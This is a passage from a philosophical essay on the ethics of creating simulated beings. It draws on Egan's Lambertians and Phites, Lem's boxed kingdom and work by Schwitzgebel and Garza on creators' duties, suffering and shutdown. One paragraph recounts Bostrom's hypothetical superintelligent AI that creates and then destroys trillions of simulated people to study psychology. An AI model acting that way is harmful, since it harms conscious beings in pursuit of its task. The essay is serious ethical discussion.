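That is 300 billion lives, without counting any other species. The Autoverse's speed makes this worse. On average, fifty years pass on the planet during each hour in Elysium, so 50 million Lambertians would die every Elysian hour.

The second step needs some defence, because natural selection requires only that some creatures leave more offspring than others, not that any of them suffer. But in a stable population, each pair of parents has, on average, two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair produces a hundred, the other ninety-eight die first, and on a planet that nobody looks after, they die of hunger, disease or predators. Creatures that don't mind injury also tend to get killed, so selection should favour something like pain, although Planet Lambert may be an exception.

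### Do the Lambertians suffer?

In chapter 28, Deluca searches Elysium's library to find out how the Lambertians deal with death. They know they will die and talk about it, but they leave corpses where they fall, and she finds no sign of grief. She can't find a clear counterpart to any human emotion, or even to physical pain. An injured Lambertian is acutely aware of its injury and acts to limit the damage, but it does so through specific instincts, without the chemical changes that spread through a human brain and alter mood. All such signals stay inside the sealed junctions between its nerve cells. Deluca starts to wonder whether Lambertians can be happy either, and then drops the question.

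Her evidence suggests that the Lambertians don't have moods like ours, but it doesn't rule out pain. A burned finger hurts before stress hormones have had time to spread, and a Lambertian junction with 2,744 separate channels could presumably carry pain as easily as anything else. But a being can be aware of an injury without suffering. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can tell that a pinprick is painful but don't mind it. A Lambertian might likewise protect a torn wing without minding the injury.

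Another Stanisław Lem story, *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, offers a test for suffering. The inventor Trurl consoles a deposed tyrant with a miniature kingdom in a box, and the tyrant taxes and beheads its subjects. When his friend Klapaucius is appalled, Trurl protests that the subjects are only electrons, which he arranged himself. Klapaucius answers that he would find nothing but electrons in Trurl's head either, and concludes that "a sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer".

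This works well for Trurl's subjects, who sob and beg like people because he built them to, but badly for the Lambertians, who don't mourn, though they protect their wounds. Anyone who applied it strictly could overlook a creature whose distress looked nothing like ours.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) also warn, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, that people readily feel for a robot with big eyes and friendly patter, but may feel too little for a conscious being that is ugly or lives in a simulation without a good display. In Elysium, Peer shows this lack of sympathy when he has to sit through the Town Meeting about the Lambertians and compares it to yet another instalment of "Attack of the Killer Bees".

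Even if the Lambertians feel no pain, their ancestors may have, and so may any of the planet's 690 million other species. Egan calls some of the animals "nonsentient" in chapter 30, but he seems to be using "sentient" as science-fiction writers often do, to mean "as intelligent as a person". In 2007 he describes the creatures that die along the way as "sentient". His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether the Lambertians suffer, because it would be enough for the animals they evolved from, or alongside, to have suffered.

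### Does moral standing depend on feeling?

If the Lambertians can't suffer or enjoy anything, it is less obvious that anyone can wrong them. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, describe three approaches to moral standing and apply them to artificial life. The last two columns of the table show what each approach implies for a Lambertian that feels no pain or pleasure, and for the mites that Lambertians herd for food, assuming the mites can feel.

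| Approach | What counts | The Lambertian | The mites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Pleasure and suffering | No claim | Some claim |
| Deontological, in the version that stresses reason | The value of a being that can reason and choose | Strong claim | Little or no claim |
| Eudaimonistic | Whether a being flourishes | Strong claim | Some claim |

The utilitarian result, that a Lambertian's painless death matters less than a mite's discomfort, seems hard to accept. The Lambertians have intentions, remember their past and know they will die. A disease that kills one of them cuts off its plans, even if dying doesn't hurt.

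Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument is that if two beings deserve different treatment, there must be some relevant difference between them, and that some possible AIs would have no such difference from human beings. They hold that only psychological and social properties can be relevant, but they don't choose between feeling and reason. What a being is made of matters only if it affects how that being thinks, feels or relates to others. On this view, creators can't justify treating the Lambertians worse just because they are numbers in a grid. But the AIs Schwitzgebel and Garza have in mind can feel joy and suffering as people do, so the argument doesn't automatically cover the Lambertians.

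McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that these debates pay too little attention to bodies. A being's body shapes what it wants and how it can act, so we have to consider its body to know what we owe it. A Lambertian, for example, can't test a complex theory alone, so separation from its team would deprive it of most of its intellectual life, whereas a human hermit can still do mathematics. Someone who considered only pain might miss this harm.

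The Lambertians might have a stronger moral claim than people do. Their nervous system is about ten times as complex as ours, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status. Some philosophers hold that nothing can exceed full human status, but others, including Shelly Kagan, think it could, because the mental abilities that are supposed to give us our status come in degrees. Complexity alone wouldn't give the Lambertians higher status, since much of their nervous system may be used for flying.

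In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers what to do when nobody can tell whether a being is a person. We may sacrifice real human interests for something that has no interests worth the sacrifice if we treat it as a person, or do it a terrible wrong if we don't. Schwitzgebel and Garza had earlier recommended that designers avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear. That advice is almost impossible to follow when the beings evolve, because microbes turn into persons by tiny steps. The creatures' status will be in doubt for a long time, and feeling won't obviously begin in any one generation.

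### A creator who waits too long

Egan turned this problem into a story a year after he published his regret. *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) follows Daniel Cliff, a billionaire who owns an enormously fast processor and wants allies more intelligent than any human. He uses the processor to evolve crab-like creatures called Phites in a simulated world.

At first, Daniel doubts that Phites are any more conscious than ordinary crabs. He erases ten million of them in an instant, leaving a few thousand promising ones to repopulate the planet, and tells himself that no extinction has ever been more painless. When they are about as intelligent as chimpanzees, he needs them to develop language, so his assistant Lucien blights their crops to force them to plan and communicate to survive. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. The method relies on this suffering, so when Daniel considers making starvation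 quicker, Lucien objects that a shorter period of hunger would give the Phites less reason to innovate.

Then the Phites begin to talk. Daniel looks through an alphabetical list of their topics and finds a single entry under G, "grief". He reads what they say about dead children, parents and friends, and that night he orders an end to death among them.

By the time the software could translate the Phites' word for grief, it was far too late. They must have been able to grieve before then, and probably before they had the word. Daniel had been waiting for them to become the equals of humans, but a creature doesn't have to be our equal to suffer. He also had a reason to set the standard high, because his project depended on the famines.

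Daniel's remedy causes new misery. To prevent overcrowding, he stops the Phites from having children, but couples keep trying to sculpt infants that never come to life, and some kill themselves. He stops the great famines but keeps food scarce enough to make the Phites work. One reviewer in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of responses to the story, compares Daniel with Frankenstein and cheers when his creatures escape into a universe of their own.

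The Elysians are much less cruel than Daniel. They don't blight crops, choose which species survive or breed the Lambertians for a purpose, so the Lambertians can at least respond to their makers as they see fit. Daniel can select for gratitude, so he promises that his creatures will be grateful. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about the related temptation to build human-level AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. Such a being's gratitude would be no evidence that its makers had treated it well.

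### Is existence a gift?

Daniel first tries to hire an AI researcher named Julie Dehghani, who refuses because of the suffering involved. He asks whether she is grateful to exist, despite her ancestors' suffering. She replies that she is, but that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and that human beings couldn't have existed any other way. She adds that a just creator would have made people directly, as in Genesis, instead of using evolution.

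The second half of her reply is weaker than it looks, because the Lambertians couldn't have come into existence any other way either. Nobody chose how to produce humanity, but Durham and his clients could have done without Planet Lambert. They had other ways to make new people, since Irene Shaw has seven hundred million descendants and Elysium's library contains software for creating children. The Elysians needed evolution only to get creatures that nobody had designed. Deluca finds Elysium a made-to-order universe with "no hidden wonders", except for the Autoverse. Planet Lambert is therefore valuable to the Elysians, but that is a poor justification for three billion years of deaths.

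Julie's first point is stronger. A starving animal suffers as much in a forest as in a simulation, so the comparison with nature doesn't make the suffering any less bad. The difference is that nobody is to blame for it in the forest. Unlike Daniel, Durham didn't aim at anyone's death, but he knew how evolution works and started it anyway. He thought intelligent life was unlikely, which partly excuses him in the case of the Lambertians, but not the animals. Deluca has a better excuse, since she never believed that anyone could run her design.

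Someone might still reply that the makers gave the Lambertians a gift, because life is better than nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza call a version of this argument the Objection from Existential Debt. In their example, a man builds a conscious robot that costs $10 a month to maintain, and later decides he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him with a couple who have a child, give him eight happy years, and then kill him painlessly to save money for a boat. The parents wouldn't have had him if they had expected to pay for his whole childhood, but that doesn't excuse them, and giving a being a good life doesn't entitle its creator to end it.

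Evolution raises a further difficulty, because the creatures that enjoy the gift are not the ones that pay for it. Take the hundred offspring from before. Suppose that the two survivors have good lives, worth 100 units each, and that the other ninety-eight die hungry, with lives slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each:

2 × 100 − 98 × 1 = 102

The total is positive, but ninety-eight of the hundred would have been better off never having lived, and nothing that happens to the two survivors makes up for that.

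For creatures whose lives are worth living, the argument leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose Deluca had changed one enzyme in *A. hydrophila* and a gentler biosphere had evolved. The Lambertians wouldn't have been better off, because other creatures would have existed instead of them. If an act harms someone only when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, giving a Lambertian a hard but worthwhile life harms nobody.

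One response is that a choice can be wrong without having a victim. A maker who could just as easily create a gentler world, but picks the harsher one, has chosen badly no matter who lives there. Primo, the first Phite to learn the truth, makes a similar complaint in *Crystal Nights*. He tells Daniel that the Phites' lives wouldn't have been so hard if Daniel had waited for a better machine, and that Daniel could have left the work to his grandchildren. A later machine might have produced different Phites, without Primo among them, but his criticism of Daniel's choice still holds.

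The non-identity problem also applies only to the decision to create. Once a particular Lambertian exists and has an infection, it is worse off if nobody treats it. So even if the problem excuses Durham for starting the planet, it can't excuse how the Elysians treat the creatures already living there.

### Duties after creation

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that making a being increases what we owe it. They compare a maker with a parent, an employer and a god, and find the employer's obligations too weak in most cases. The comparison with a god fits someone who runs a simulated world and can adjust its inhabitants' minds, cause disasters or raise the dead. They say such a person probably has a duty to prevent the inhabitants' needless suffering. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel extend the idea to simpler artificial creatures, whose makers may have obligations like a pet owner's.

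Some Elysians accept responsibility for the Lambertians. In chapter 24, Elaine Sanderson tells the Town Meeting that the Lambertians are "in our care at every moment". In chapter 26, Deluca decides that she can't disclaim responsibility for their fate, even though she can't take credit for their minds. Yet predators eat Lambertians and many die young of disease, while Elysians die only if they choose to. For most of their history, the Elysians could have changed any cell on the planet. Sanderson and Repetto argue about whether to tell the Lambertians the truth, but neither suggests curing their diseases.

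Responsibility extends beyond the people who study the planet to other Elysians. Schwitzgebel and Garza also hold that members of a society share the blame if they knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm its AIs. Deluca says the average Elysian sees the planet as just another kind of entertainment.

The Elysians might defend themselves by appealing to the Lambertians' independence. Secretly removing a disease would change the evidence from which the Lambertians work out how their world functions, and if the Elysians interfered repeatedly, they would be deciding the Lambertians' history. Lem's constructors face the same difficulty. Trurl proposes elections for the tyrant's subjects, but Klapaucius points out that Trurl programmed them to be lords and vassals and would have to rebuild their whole society first. Klapaucius has no answer when Trurl then asks where changing a society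 ends and tampering with minds begins.

This defence has some force, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Daniel's ban on children went so badly partly because he imposed it without asking. The Elysians' own rule against contact kept them from asking the Lambertians whether they wanted medicine. They preserved the Lambertians' independence by letting some of them die of diseases they might have wanted cured.

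The Elysians are stricter about experiments. Repetto tests his theories only on parts of simulated Lambertian brains, because he thinks modelling a whole one would be "grossly unethical". He is avoiding what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls "mind crime", which is harm done to conscious beings inside a computer's own processes. In Bostrom's main example, a superintelligent AI creates trillions of detailed simulated people to study human psychology, then destroys them when it has learned enough.

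Repetto's scruple is hard to reconcile with the rest of Elysian practice, since any founder may copy the whole planet, including every conscious Lambertian. The Elysians could fairly reply that a brain in an experiment exists only to serve the experimenter, while a Lambertian on a copied planet has a life of its own. But a founder might copy the planet merely to win an argument about contact, and the rules would not protect the copies from whatever happened next.

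### Would it be wrong to switch the planet off?

In chapter 28, before she learns that Durham has already tried to freeze the Autoverse, Deluca suggests that the Elysians stop running it. She says this wouldn't harm the Lambertians, because it would launch them just as Durham's shutdown launched Elysium. "There's no question of genocide," she says. Her claim depends entirely on the dust theory.

| What the Elysians do | If minds need a working computer | If the dust theory is true |
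|---|---|---|
| Pause the planet and restart it later | Nobody on it notices | Nobody on it notices |
| Stop it for good but keep a saved state | Every life ends, unless someone restarts it | Every life continues elsewhere |
| Stop it and delete everything | Every life ends for good | Every life continues elsewhere |
| Run it in the first place | They bring about all its lives and suffering | They bring about nothing that wouldn't exist anyway |

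Deluca has better evidence for the last column than any reader does, since she is still alive in Elysium after Durham deleted it on Earth. Even so, she ought to be nearly certain before acting on it. If ten million Lambertians are alive and she is 99 per cent sure the theory is true, stopping the planet for good would still cause 100,000 deaths on average.

The bottom row shows what else her argument would excuse. If stopping the planet harms nobody because the Lambertians exist in the dust regardless, then starting it harmed nobody either, and Egan has nothing to regret. Daniel could also say that his famines harmed nobody. Her argument implies that no creator can ever harm a creature, so it is a poor guide to what creators owe.

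Deluca doesn't apply this reasoning consistently. In chapter 32, when Durham can't stop the software in Thomas Riemann's pyramid to evacuate it, she retches at the thought of the thousands or millions of people who may be trapped inside. If the dust will carry on the Lambertians' lives, it should carry on theirs too. She could reply that a collapse, unlike a clean stop, might become part of what those people experience. But their experience just before the collapse need not have hinted at it, so by her reasoning they should also have a future in which it doesn't happen.

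Without the dust theory, stopping the planet for good would be a mass killing, even if it were painless. If the creator was wrong to start the simulation, killing its inhabitants would not put that right. The option still tempts a creator who feels guilty, because it would prevent all future suffering. Trurl is about to shout that he will destroy the kingdom in the box when he realises what he is saying and chokes on the word.

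Saving a being's state is better than deleting it because a later generation can still correct a mistake, although storage does nothing for a being that nobody restarts. Daniel stores enough information to bring back the last Phites who died before he abolished death, though not their distant ancestors. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, took a similar precaution in November 2025, when it committed to preserving its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, citing the models' possible welfare as one reason.

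The Elysians have another, much worse kind of backup. Their central library holds Deluca's original biosphere seed, and since the Autoverse is deterministic, running it would recreate exactly the same Lambertians. It would also repeat every famine and early death of the previous three billion years. Durham copies the library for the evacuation, so he and Deluca presumably take the seed with them into their new universe.
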